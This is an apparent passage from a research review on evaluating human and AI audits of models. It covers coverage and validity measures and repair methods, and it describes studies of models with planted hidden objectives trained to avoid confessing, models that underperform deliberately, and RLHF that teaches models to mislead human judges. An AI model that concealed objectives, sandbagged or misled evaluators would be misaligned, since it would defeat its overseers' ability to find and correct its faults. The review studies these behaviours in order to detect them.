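| Probes produced more failures | 5% → 25.6% | 60% → 60% | 1.5% → 1.5% |
| Auditors raised more false alarms | 5% → 5% | 60% → 60% | 1.5% → 14.2% |
| Auditors missed fewer failures | 17% → 17% | 26% → 97% | 0% → 0% |

The agents improved the audit in the first and third cases and made it worse in the second. The HAAC study can't distinguish between these cases.

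Park and colleagues suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents. The experts could start with the 558 probes already collected, which would take about 37 hours in total if two experts each spent two minutes per probe. Their verdicts would estimate q for each condition, and comparing them with the auditors' recorded verdicts would give h and f. For much larger audits, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes how to have an AI judge rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the AI's ratings are less predictive.

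The remaining steps are an inference from these studies, and Park and colleagues do not propose them. A new experiment should randomly assign auditors to one of four groups: no agents, the Scenario Generator alone, the Detector and Report Generator alone, or all three. Each person should work in only one group, because suggestions seen in one group could affect their work in another. This would require more people than the original study, in which each auditor served as their own comparison.

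Auditors should answer the question "Did the assistant fail?" before the Detector's verdict appears and again afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, similarly revealed the model's labels only after people had recorded their own. The change between the two answers would show the Detector's influence without another model having to guess what the auditor meant. But committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it, so some auditors in each group should answer only once, at the end.

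A separate test could hold the probes constant by having new auditors all judge the same conversations, which experts had already assessed. Some of the flags shown to the auditors would be deliberately wrong. If auditors accepted these flags much more often than they raised the same false alarms unaided, the cause would have to be deference, since they had sent no probes of their own.

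## Do audits find the faults that are really there?

If experts judged all 558 of HAAC's probes perfectly, their verdicts would cover only the failures that somebody had provoked. The shopping assistant might have many others. To judge an audit, it helps to look beyond the number of failures reported and ask how many are genuine and how many the auditor missed:

validity = genuine failures reported / all failures reported

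coverage = genuine failures reported / all failures the model has

Suppose a model has 120 kinds of failure. One auditor reports 40, of which 20 are genuine, so validity is 50% and coverage is 17%. Another reports 25, of which 24 are genuine, so validity is 96% and coverage is 20%. Simply counting reports would favour the first auditor, even though the second found more genuine failures.

Most user studies report the number of failures found or a rate based on that number, such as AdaTest's failures per minute or HAAC's success rates. IKIWISI reports the correlation between users' ratings and F1, which measures whether ratings follow accuracy rather than how many of the model's faults users find. Researchers rarely measure coverage, the share of a model's faults that an audit finds, because nobody has a complete list of those faults.

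A partial list of faults can help, depending on where it came from. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested BenchGuard, a program that uses language models to find mistakes in benchmarks. Experts had independently found 24 issues in 50 bioinformatics tasks, and five language models together matched 20 of them exactly. For another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the list was 12 defects that the researchers' own audit had found and the benchmark's creators had confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of these, but this is weaker evidence of coverage because a defect that BenchGuard can't detect would probably not be on the list.

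Tu and colleagues therefore call this measure "known-issue recovery". They are equally careful about validity, since a finding that isn't on the experts' list may be a false alarm or a defect the experts missed. For example, nine specialists had helped check ScienceAgentBench, but one task's instructions still named a different data file from the one its reference solution used.

### Planting a fault for auditors to find

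Researchers can be sure a model has at least one fault if they plant it themselves, as they do in auditing games. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a model trained to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same fault. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors could not identify these models just by sending inputs and reading outputs, which is the only access that most auditors of commercial models have.

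People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some agree with users who are wrong, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

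The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

### Which tools helped the AI investigator

Three of the tools bypass a model's usual way of answering. With text completion, the target model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying in a chat. With user sampling, the target model writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the target model must continue it. Each tool had a basic version, where the investigator wrote its own inputs, and an assisted version, where another language model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

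| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and basic text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% |

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An investigator limited to chat rarely found this behaviour, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. With user sampling, the target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the assisted tool, the investigator found the behaviour in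 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, often produced answers that admitted to faults the model didn't have. Petri's results helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, 41 of 64 runs found the model's habit of agreeing with users, up from 17, but only 37 found a bias about animal welfare, down from 60. Investigators that read Petri's summaries sent only about a third as many probes of their own.

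The investigator ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, it never used that tool. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator mistook this for flattery.

How researchers trained the target model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. On that harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training. How well an auditor or tool appears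 to work can therefore depend on how the fault was planted.

### What an AI investigator can show about people

AuditBench measures whether the investigator finds a single fault, but not whether the other reported faults are real. A successful run may contain one correct guess and nine false alarms. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

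Human auditors would probably face some of the same difficulty. If a model shows its bias only to users from Anthropic, a human auditor also has to think of claiming to work there. The ranking of the tools is less likely to hold for people. A person might try text completion when it was available, or recognise the significance of rising enthusiasm, but might not have the patience to read the hundreds of outputs an assisted tool can return. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same models and tools.

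Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internals, whereas ordinary training may spread a fault more widely. Somebody had also already thought of every planted behaviour, so success in these games is only indirect evidence that auditors can find faults nobody suspected.

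### Estimating what two auditors missed

Capture–recapture can estimate what share of the existing faults an audit finds, without planting any faults. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two auditors work separately on the same model. One finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and four are on both lists. The first auditor therefore found four of the second auditor's ten failures, or 40%. If that is also the share of all failures that the first auditor found, the 12 on their list are 40% of the total:

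estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures, so their estimated joint coverage is 18/30, or 60%.

The estimate is unstable because the overlap is so small. With three shared failures instead of four, the estimated total would be 40 and the coverage 48%. With five, the total would be 24 and the coverage 71%. The auditors also have to decide which failures are the same. If one reports that a classifier mislabels "I am an immigrant myself" and the other reports that it mislabels "I am an undocumented new hire", counting these as one failure increases the overlap and raises the estimated coverage.

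False alarms can have the opposite effect. If two failures on each list are false alarms, and the lists share none of them, removing them lowers the estimate to 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The auditors have then found 14 genuine failures between them, or 70% of the estimated total.

The calculation assumes that a failure found by one auditor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when the auditors share blind spots. Suppose the model also makes 30 mistakes about Hawaiian culture that neither auditor would recognise. Their lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 30 failures, but the true total is 60 and they have found only 30% of them.

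The estimate can be just as wrong when the same failures are merely harder for every auditor to find. In the next example, each auditor has a 50% chance of finding each easy failure and a 5% chance of finding each hard one.

| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Each auditor finds, on average | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both find, on average | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

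The estimated total is 12 × 12 / 5.1, or about 28. Together the auditors find about 19 failures, so their coverage appears to be 67% but is actually 32%. Almost all the failures they both find are easy ones, so the overlap provides little information about the hard ones.

Choosing auditors with different backgrounds reduces this problem, while giving them all suggestions from the same AI agent could make it worse. If auditors divide the work, however, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Researchers could combine methods by planting a few difficult faults, checking how many the auditors find, and comparing that with the capture–recapture estimate.

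### When a wrong answer convinces the auditor

Coverage also falls when a probe draws out a faulty answer but the auditor accepts it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes this more likely. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as a reward for the first. This training can reward convincing mistakes if people approve of them.

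The experiments used two small models, based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. The Llama 2 model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The DeepSeek-Coder model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

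| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in people's approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before → after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first reading condition, people did worse after the training than if they had tossed a coin.

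People would have caught about 53 of every 100 wrong answers before training with the general-preference reward, but only 30 afterwards. An auditor who counted the wrong answers people caught could therefore report a large improvement, even though the model was no more accurate.

The programming task helps explain how this happens. The students usually checked programs with a few simple tests, and the training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. After the training, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote while failing many harder ones. These programs were also more difficult to read, so students had to rely more on their tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before the training, so lack of effort was not the cause.

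Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code and found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

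Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference condition with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they reintroduced the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two conditions.

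Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies still have to shorten inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those trained models still matters. It is unclear how far this finding applies to models whose training lets them learn the correct answer.

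### Whether early errors colour later judgements

An auditor's judgment of an AI system may depend on whether they see its failures or its good answers first. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw correct outputs first relied too heavily on the system and made more mistakes, while those who saw errors first underestimated it.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much smaller effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a classifier had supposedly drawn a box around a person's face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the real face area the participant's box covered.

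In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 photographs, with correct boxes on 60% of them. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. The groups' average scores were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. The difficulty of the photographs affected scores far more, with scores of 0.88 on easy ones and 0.62 on difficult ones.

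Order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs with a misplaced box. Among people who had seen more errors early on, final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups, so they were slightly less inclined to follow the classifier. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed the classifier had been updated in between. Their average score in the second session was 0.78 whether the classifier had been good or bad in the first.

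These results are reassuring for people who correct a fixed series of outputs. But an interactive auditor chooses each probe after seeing the last answer, so an early error can also change what they look at next. Participants in Nourani and colleagues' study chose which items to inspect but couldn't correct the outputs, which may help explain why order mattered more there.

### People and automated search

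Automated search avoids some human limits, such as fatigue and slow writing. *ProbeLLM*, a program from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones. Some explore unfamiliar topics, and others are small variations on an earlier question. ProbeLLM uses only questions with answers it can check, often by searching the web or running code.

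To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

score = failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

The failure rate is the share of new questions built on that candidate that the target model got wrong. n is the number of attempts on the candidate, N is the number on the question it came from, and β sets how strongly the program favours less explored options. If β is 1 and N is 12, a candidate with five failures in ten attempts scores about 1.00, while one with no failures in two attempts scores about 1.11. ProbeLLM would try the second candidate next because two attempts are too few to rule it out. Human auditors also choose between testing the same area further and looking elsewhere, but usually by intuition.

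Llama 3.1 8B, the target model, got between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the starting benchmark. It got 38% to 67% wrong with AutoDetect and 35% to 46% with PAIR, two other automated methods. These figures measure how efficiently each method finds failures, but not what share of all failures it found.

Huang and colleagues also grouped similar failures into clusters to roughly count the kinds of failure. ProbeLLM's questions produced 19 clusters for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with four from the existing benchmarks, although the grouping program left 37% of ProbeLLM's failures outside any cluster. The difference suggests a wider search, but the total number of clusters in the model is unknown. Capture–recapture would not solve this problem, because ProbeLLM builds its questions from the benchmarks, so the two sets of failures are not independent.

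Huang and colleagues had people check the quality of the test cases but did not ask them to search the same models for failures, so we can't say whether ProbeLLM finds more or fewer faults than a human auditor would. Comparing ProbeLLM's error rates with AdaTest's failures per minute wouldn't help, because the models, tasks and measures all differ.

Other studies come closer to comparing human and automated audits directly. Gao and colleagues compared people using AdaVision with the program Domino, but they measured failure rates rather than coverage. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents on the model that Marks and colleagues' human teams had audited. A fair comparison would also need the same tools, budget and standard of success.

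A better experiment would plant faults in a model and give equal budgets for finding them to people working alone, an automated program, and people using that program. Judges would then check whether each reported failure was valid, without knowing who had reported it. Some faults should require local or personal knowledge, as the Hawaiian pineapple puzzle did, because a search limited to checkable answers would miss them.

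## Does closing the gaps an audit finds make a model better aligned?

After an audit finds failures, developers can train the model on them and check whether the failures are gone. The result can support three claims, depending on how they check. The weakest is that the model now handles the cases the auditor found. A stronger claim is that it also handles new cases of the same kind and has no new faults elsewhere. The strongest is that its behaviour matches people's intentions more widely, including in situations the audit didn't cover.

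Suppose an auditor finds 40 neutral sentences about immigration that a sentiment classifier labels negative. The developer corrects the labels, trains the classifier on 20 of the sentences and holds out the other 20. If the classifier then gets the first 20 right, it may have memorised them. If it also gets the held-out 20 right, it has learned something more general, but this could be the rule "anything about immigration is neutral". To rule that out, the developer also has to test the classifier on positive and negative sentences about immigration, and on sentences about other subjects. A classifier could pass all of these tests and still not do what its users want. For example, a company that uses it to find unhappy customers might miss the ones who complain politely.

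A perfect score on the held-out sentences also leaves some doubt. A classifier that still failed on 14% of such sentences would get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time. If all 40 sentences came from one AdaTest search, where each suggestion builds on earlier ones, some of the held-out sentences may be close copies of the training sentences. Holding out a whole subtopic would be a harder test.

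The IKIWISI study exposed mismatches but included no repair, so it tests none of the three claims. The practitioners who tried HAAC wanted to replay a failed conversation after a fix, but that would test only the weakest claim.

### Repair with the failures themselves

With AdaTest, the developer searches for failures, fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of new examples), and then searches again. In one example, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment classifier on tests like the ones about immigration, and it stopped labelling the neutral statements negative. But it also began labelling strong opinions, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. Another search found these new errors, and another round of training removed them.

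To measure side effects, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired two classifiers built on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. One detected whether two questions had the same meaning, and the other classified sentiment. CheckList, the older testing method, supplied tests on 53 topics for the first classifier and 39 for the second. A classifier failed a topic if it got more than 20% of that topic's tests wrong. The first failed 22 topics and the second failed 11.

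The researchers chose six topics with high failure rates for each classifier and prepared repair examples in two ways, either taking 50 per topic from CheckList or running AdaTest's cycle until new failures became hard to find. AdaTest's cycle took three or four rounds on average and produced about 42 examples per topic for the question classifier and 56 for the sentiment classifier. During fine-tuning, they mixed the repair examples with an equal amount of the original training data so that the classifiers wouldn't lose what they had already learned.

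After repair with AdaTest's examples from six topics, the question classifier passed 11 topics it had failed before, and no topic went from passing to failing. At least five of those 11 were not among the six, so the repair carried over to topics that it had no examples from. Repair with CheckList's examples often made the classifier fail other topics, even though CheckList's own tests determined which topics passed.

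The researchers also tested accuracy on each classifier's usual data and on a harder dataset from another source.

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, usual | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Question pairs, harder (PAWS) | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, usual | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder (DynaSent) | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

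These results support the second claim, though the repair was far from complete. Half of the question classifier's failing topics still failed, and a topic that passed could have nearly one wrong answer in five. On PAWS, the repaired classifier did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the usual question pairs also fell by a small but statistically significant 0.8 points.

The failures after a single round of repair came largely from shortcuts the model learned in training. For example, after training on pairs like "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which mean the same thing, the question classifier also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. No CheckList topic covered exactly this mistake, but AdaTest's next search found it. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that their repairs may have introduced other faults that their tests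 missed.

The software team that used AdaTest had a similar experience when one member spent about three hours repairing its task-recognition model. The model had missed tasks in passive sentences, such as "the experiment will be run next week". After learning to recognise these, it also wrongly flagged "the event will be attended by the dean", which the next round corrected. On two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training, the model's F1 score rose from 51.4% and 54.4% before any repair to 77.3% and 76.5%. The team's earlier repair, with examples written by GPT-3, had reached about 66% on both. These datasets come closer to testing what the team wanted the model to do, but they still cover only one narrow task.

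The AdaVision experiments included a comparison that the AdaTest experiments lacked. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the image classifier ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics that had produced many failures. They fine-tuned another copy on 600 images retrieved with plain descriptions, such as "an image of a banana".

| Accuracy on | Before | After plain images | After AdaVision images |
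|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google images from the 30 topics | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 contrasting topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the classifier's usual test | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Same six objects in five harder datasets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| All objects in those datasets | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

Gao and colleagues used the contrasting topics to check for overcorrection. The classifier had often mistaken lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé, so they tested whether the repaired version could still recognise consommé. They found no overcorrection, and the improvement held up on images from a different source. This is good evidence for the second claim.

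But the plain images alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on new images from the topics, so more than half of the improvement might have come from any extra pictures of bananas and lemons, without an audit. On the same objects in the harder datasets, the plain images produced 4.1 of the 6.0 points gained. The experiment also covered only six kinds of object and one round of repair, and Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more.

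Fixing a model is harder when the auditor records only a pass or a fail. For an image classifier, the developer can usually infer the right answer from the topic, since a picture of a lemon should get the label "lemon". But if a model writes a bad caption, the developer can't tell from a "fail" what a good caption would be. Someone has to write correct captions, or draw correct boxes for an object detector, before the usual kind of fine-tuning can begin.

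### Repair by marking where the model should look

When a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, the auditor has no wrong label to correct. But if a saliency map reveals the problem, the auditor can mark the part of the picture the model should have used. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) used such marks as training data in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*.

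The classifier labelled photographs of people as men or women, and sometimes relied on things like bicycles or kitchenware. An annotator checked the saliency map for each of 750 photographs. A map was reasonable if the highlighted area showed enough to tell whether the person was a man or a woman and included nothing irrelevant. When a map was unreasonable or the classifier's answer was wrong, the annotator drew the area it should have used, which produced 295 drawings.

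For each of these photographs, fine-tuning then reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = w × prediction loss + (1 − w) × attention loss

The prediction loss measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label, and the attention loss measures how far its saliency map is from the person's drawing. Suppose the map gives a bicycle 0.9 and its rider 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the drawing gives them 0 and 1. The average difference is 0.85. If training changes the map's values to 0.1 and 0.8, the average difference falls to 0.15. The map comes from calculations inside the classifier, so training can change the map only by changing the classifier. The developer can choose a low w for photographs where the answer was right and only the map was wrong.

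Gao, Sun and colleagues tested the resulting model on another 750 photographs and compared it with a version they had fine-tuned without the drawings. Three people judged the maps by majority vote.

| | Without drawings | With drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
| Right answer, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong answer, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

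The share of reasonable maps rose from 45.2% to 81.6%, and this improvement carried over to new photographs. Accuracy rose only from 82.1% to 82.9%, a difference of six photographs that wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy may have changed so little because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. If bicycles appeared more often with men in both, ignoring bicycles would not have improved accuracy.

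The drawings also made the maps less useful for finding errors. Without them, 101 of the 134 wrong answers had an unreasonable map, so an auditor who checked only answers with unreasonable maps would have found three-quarters of the errors. With the drawings, the same method would have found 34 of 128. Among answers with a reasonable map, the share that were wrong rose from 10% to 15%. Gao, Sun and colleagues noticed that the highlighted areas had shrunk, sometimes until they contained nothing recognisable, and suspect this caused some of the errors.

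An older method of training on such drawings increased the overlap between its maps and the areas people had marked from 0.19 to 0.29 (IoU), but the share of its maps that people judged reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. A developer who relied on the overlap score would have seen progress, although the maps covered more of the background as well as more of the person.

The drawings improved accuracy more when there were few training photographs. With one photograph of a man and one of a woman, they raised AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, by 7.7%. With 50 of each, they raised it by 1.9%.

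*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes DeepFuse, a tool for the same kind of repair, and tests it on a cue that actually misleads the classifier. The researchers added a green star to a third of the training photographs of men. In the repair and test sets, they added the star to every photograph of a woman and to none of the photographs of men. Before repair, the classifier had learned to associate stars with men and was right on only 47.6% of the test photographs.

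DeepFuse groups photographs by the objects the classifier relied on and draws a suggested outline around the relevant object, which in this case is the person. The auditor can accept the outline or redraw it. Twelve people, most of them experienced in building image classifiers, spent about 25 minutes each on this step. Fine-tuning took at least a few hours, so they returned the next day to examine the results.

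| | Accuracy | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| After fine-tuning with marked regions (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Marking the regions added about four points of accuracy, after ordinary fine-tuning had already added 31. Neither gain proves that the classifier had stopped using the star. Only women had stars in both the repair and test photographs, so a classifier could have scored well by learning the opposite rule, that a star means a woman. The marked regions should discourage this, because they direct the classifier towards the person. The researchers would need to test the classifier on photographs of men with stars to find out whether it still used the star.

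Both methods also assume that the auditor knows which evidence the model should use. Six of DeepFuse's 12 users said this choice could be subjective. Gao, Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises emotions. An athlete's face may be neutral while the background shows her winning a medal, so an auditor who marked only the face would train the model to ignore the best evidence.

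### Training on human judgements of similarity

The repairs so far started from failures that people found one at a time. Another approach is to make a model's overall similarity judgments more humanlike. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) presents a method for this called AligNet.

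They argue that vision models capture fine similarities better than broad ones. A model may place two breeds of dog close together but fail to represent what a dog and a fish have in common. One classifier, ViT-B, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The human data came from an odd-one-out game, in which people saw three pictures and picked the one that belonged least. Collecting enough of these choices to retrain a large model would be expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues built a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices. They applied a simple mathematical transformation to an existing vision model's representations, adjusting it until the similarities between pictures predicted people's choices and their uncertainty. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new trials. Guessing would give 33.3%, and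 the best possible score is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

The teacher then played the game on pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the pictures by the teacher's similarities, so that a typical set of three contained two related pictures and one outsider. For each set, the teacher gave the probability that each picture was the odd one out. Finally, they fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

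divergence = Σ t × ln(t / s)

Here t is the teacher's probability for a picture and s is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18. It is zero when the two match. Because the training uses probabilities instead of a single answer, the student also learns which cases are uncertain.

To test the student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human choices at three levels of abstraction: broad differences between categories, fine distinctions within one category, and the boundaries between categories. On sets from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. People agreed with each other only 62% of the time. A model can exceed that figure because it only has to match the majority, and individual people often don't.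 On fine distinctions within a category, most models improved from 46–58% to about 60%. At category boundaries, many models were already close to the limit set by human disagreement before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, did about as well as the better vision models had before training, or slightly better.

The training also helped with ordinary image tasks. When the models had to learn categories from one labelled picture per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The models also did better when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that models often misclassify but people find easier.

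This supports the second claim more broadly than the other repairs do, because the benefits extended to tasks and datasets that the training hadn't targeted. However, the work started from a fixed set of human choices, not an auditor's search for failures, and the experiments didn't test whether the models did what a user intended. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the work "a step towards building more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". Better accuracy on unfamiliar pictures is one reason to trust a model, but trust also depends on how the model acts on what it recognises.

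### From perceptual alignment to alignment

Closing the gaps may have a wider benefit because people express their intentions in terms of what they perceive. Someone might ask a model to find every picture of an animal or to warn them about crosswalks. A model that represents lizards as similar to fruit may misapply the word "animal" in a case its developers never tested. A model whose perception is closer to people's should interpret more such requests correctly. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* similarly suggests that understanding where networks differ from people can help developers build better and more robust AI.

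This argument is plausible for failures that begin with misperception, but many failures begin elsewhere. A shopping assistant could read a supplement's label exactly as the shopper does and still recommend it because its developer rewarded it for sales. Making its perception more humanlike would not change its aim. The same is true of the AuditBench model that subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Terry and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as producing the intended outcomes without undesirable side effects. They also cite a list of things a model might align with, including a person's instructions, interests and values. Accurate perception can help a model serve any of these, but it doesn't determine which one the model pursues.

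A model can also serve people well when its assessments differ from theirs. Terry and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that surprised experts at first but proved excellent. If developers had treated that surprise as a failure and trained the program to avoid such moves, it would have played worse. Some human perceptions are also mistaken, as the checker-shadow illusion shows.

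Perceptual alignment also has several dimensions, so a repair cannot raise it as a single quantity. *MAME* used people's feedback to compare their perception with that of image models, and found that the two matched well on high-level image features but not on low-level ones. A developer therefore has to decide which similarities matter for the model's purpose. For a navigation aid, it may be enough that the model identifies crosswalks as its user would.

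Perceptual alignment is therefore not sufficient for alignment, and it isn't always necessary. How much a perceptual repair helps depends on how many of a model's harmful failures come from misperception, which none of these repair experiments measured.

### Are humanlike errors easier to catch?

Supporters of perceptual alignment can reply that it helps people supervise a model even if it doesn't change the model's aims. If a model perceives a scene roughly as its user does, the user can better foresee where the model will go wrong and check what it did. Terry and colleagues treat this kind of checking as part of alignment. They use the term "evaluation alignment" for designing a model or its interface so that users can verify and understand the output.

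AligNet provides some indirect support. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty with the time people took to choose, since people tend to be slower when they are unsure. For broadly different categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards, so the trained models were more likely to be uncertain about the sets that people found difficult. This might help users predict when such a model needs checking, but the experiment did not test whether they could.

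Other evidence suggests that a model can become harder to check as it becomes more humanlike. In Gao, Sun and colleagues' experiment, more of the wrong answers came with saliency maps that looked reasonable. The model may also start to share people's mistakes, which a human auditor would have trouble noticing.

We can estimate the size of that risk from Liu and colleagues' results on small pictures. For one of their classifiers, errors overlapped little with those in a set of human labels (κ of about 0.1), and the human label was correct for 72% of the pictures the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier became more humanlike but no more accurate, so that its errors overlapped with people's as much as they did with another classifier's (κ of about 0.56). The human label would then be correct for only about 30% of its errors, so a person checking its answers would catch far fewer mistakes.

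AligNet's training doesn't necessarily have this effect, because a model can match people's sense of similarity without copying their errors, and the trained models often became more accurate. An experiment could measure both effects by giving people a model before and after such training. They would first predict which pictures it would get wrong, then try to find the errors in its answers. The training would have helped if people caught a larger share of the errors, or if the model made so many fewer errors that they missed fewer overall.

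Testing the strongest claim, that closing these gaps makes a model better aligned, would require more than pictures with known labels. People who took no part in the audit would use the repaired model for their own purposes, such as finding their way along an unfamiliar street, and judge whether it did what they wanted and whether it caused any new problems. Some of them should unknowingly use a copy given the same amount of ordinary training instead. Otherwise the audit might get credit for an improvement that more data alone would have produced, as with AdaVision's plain images.
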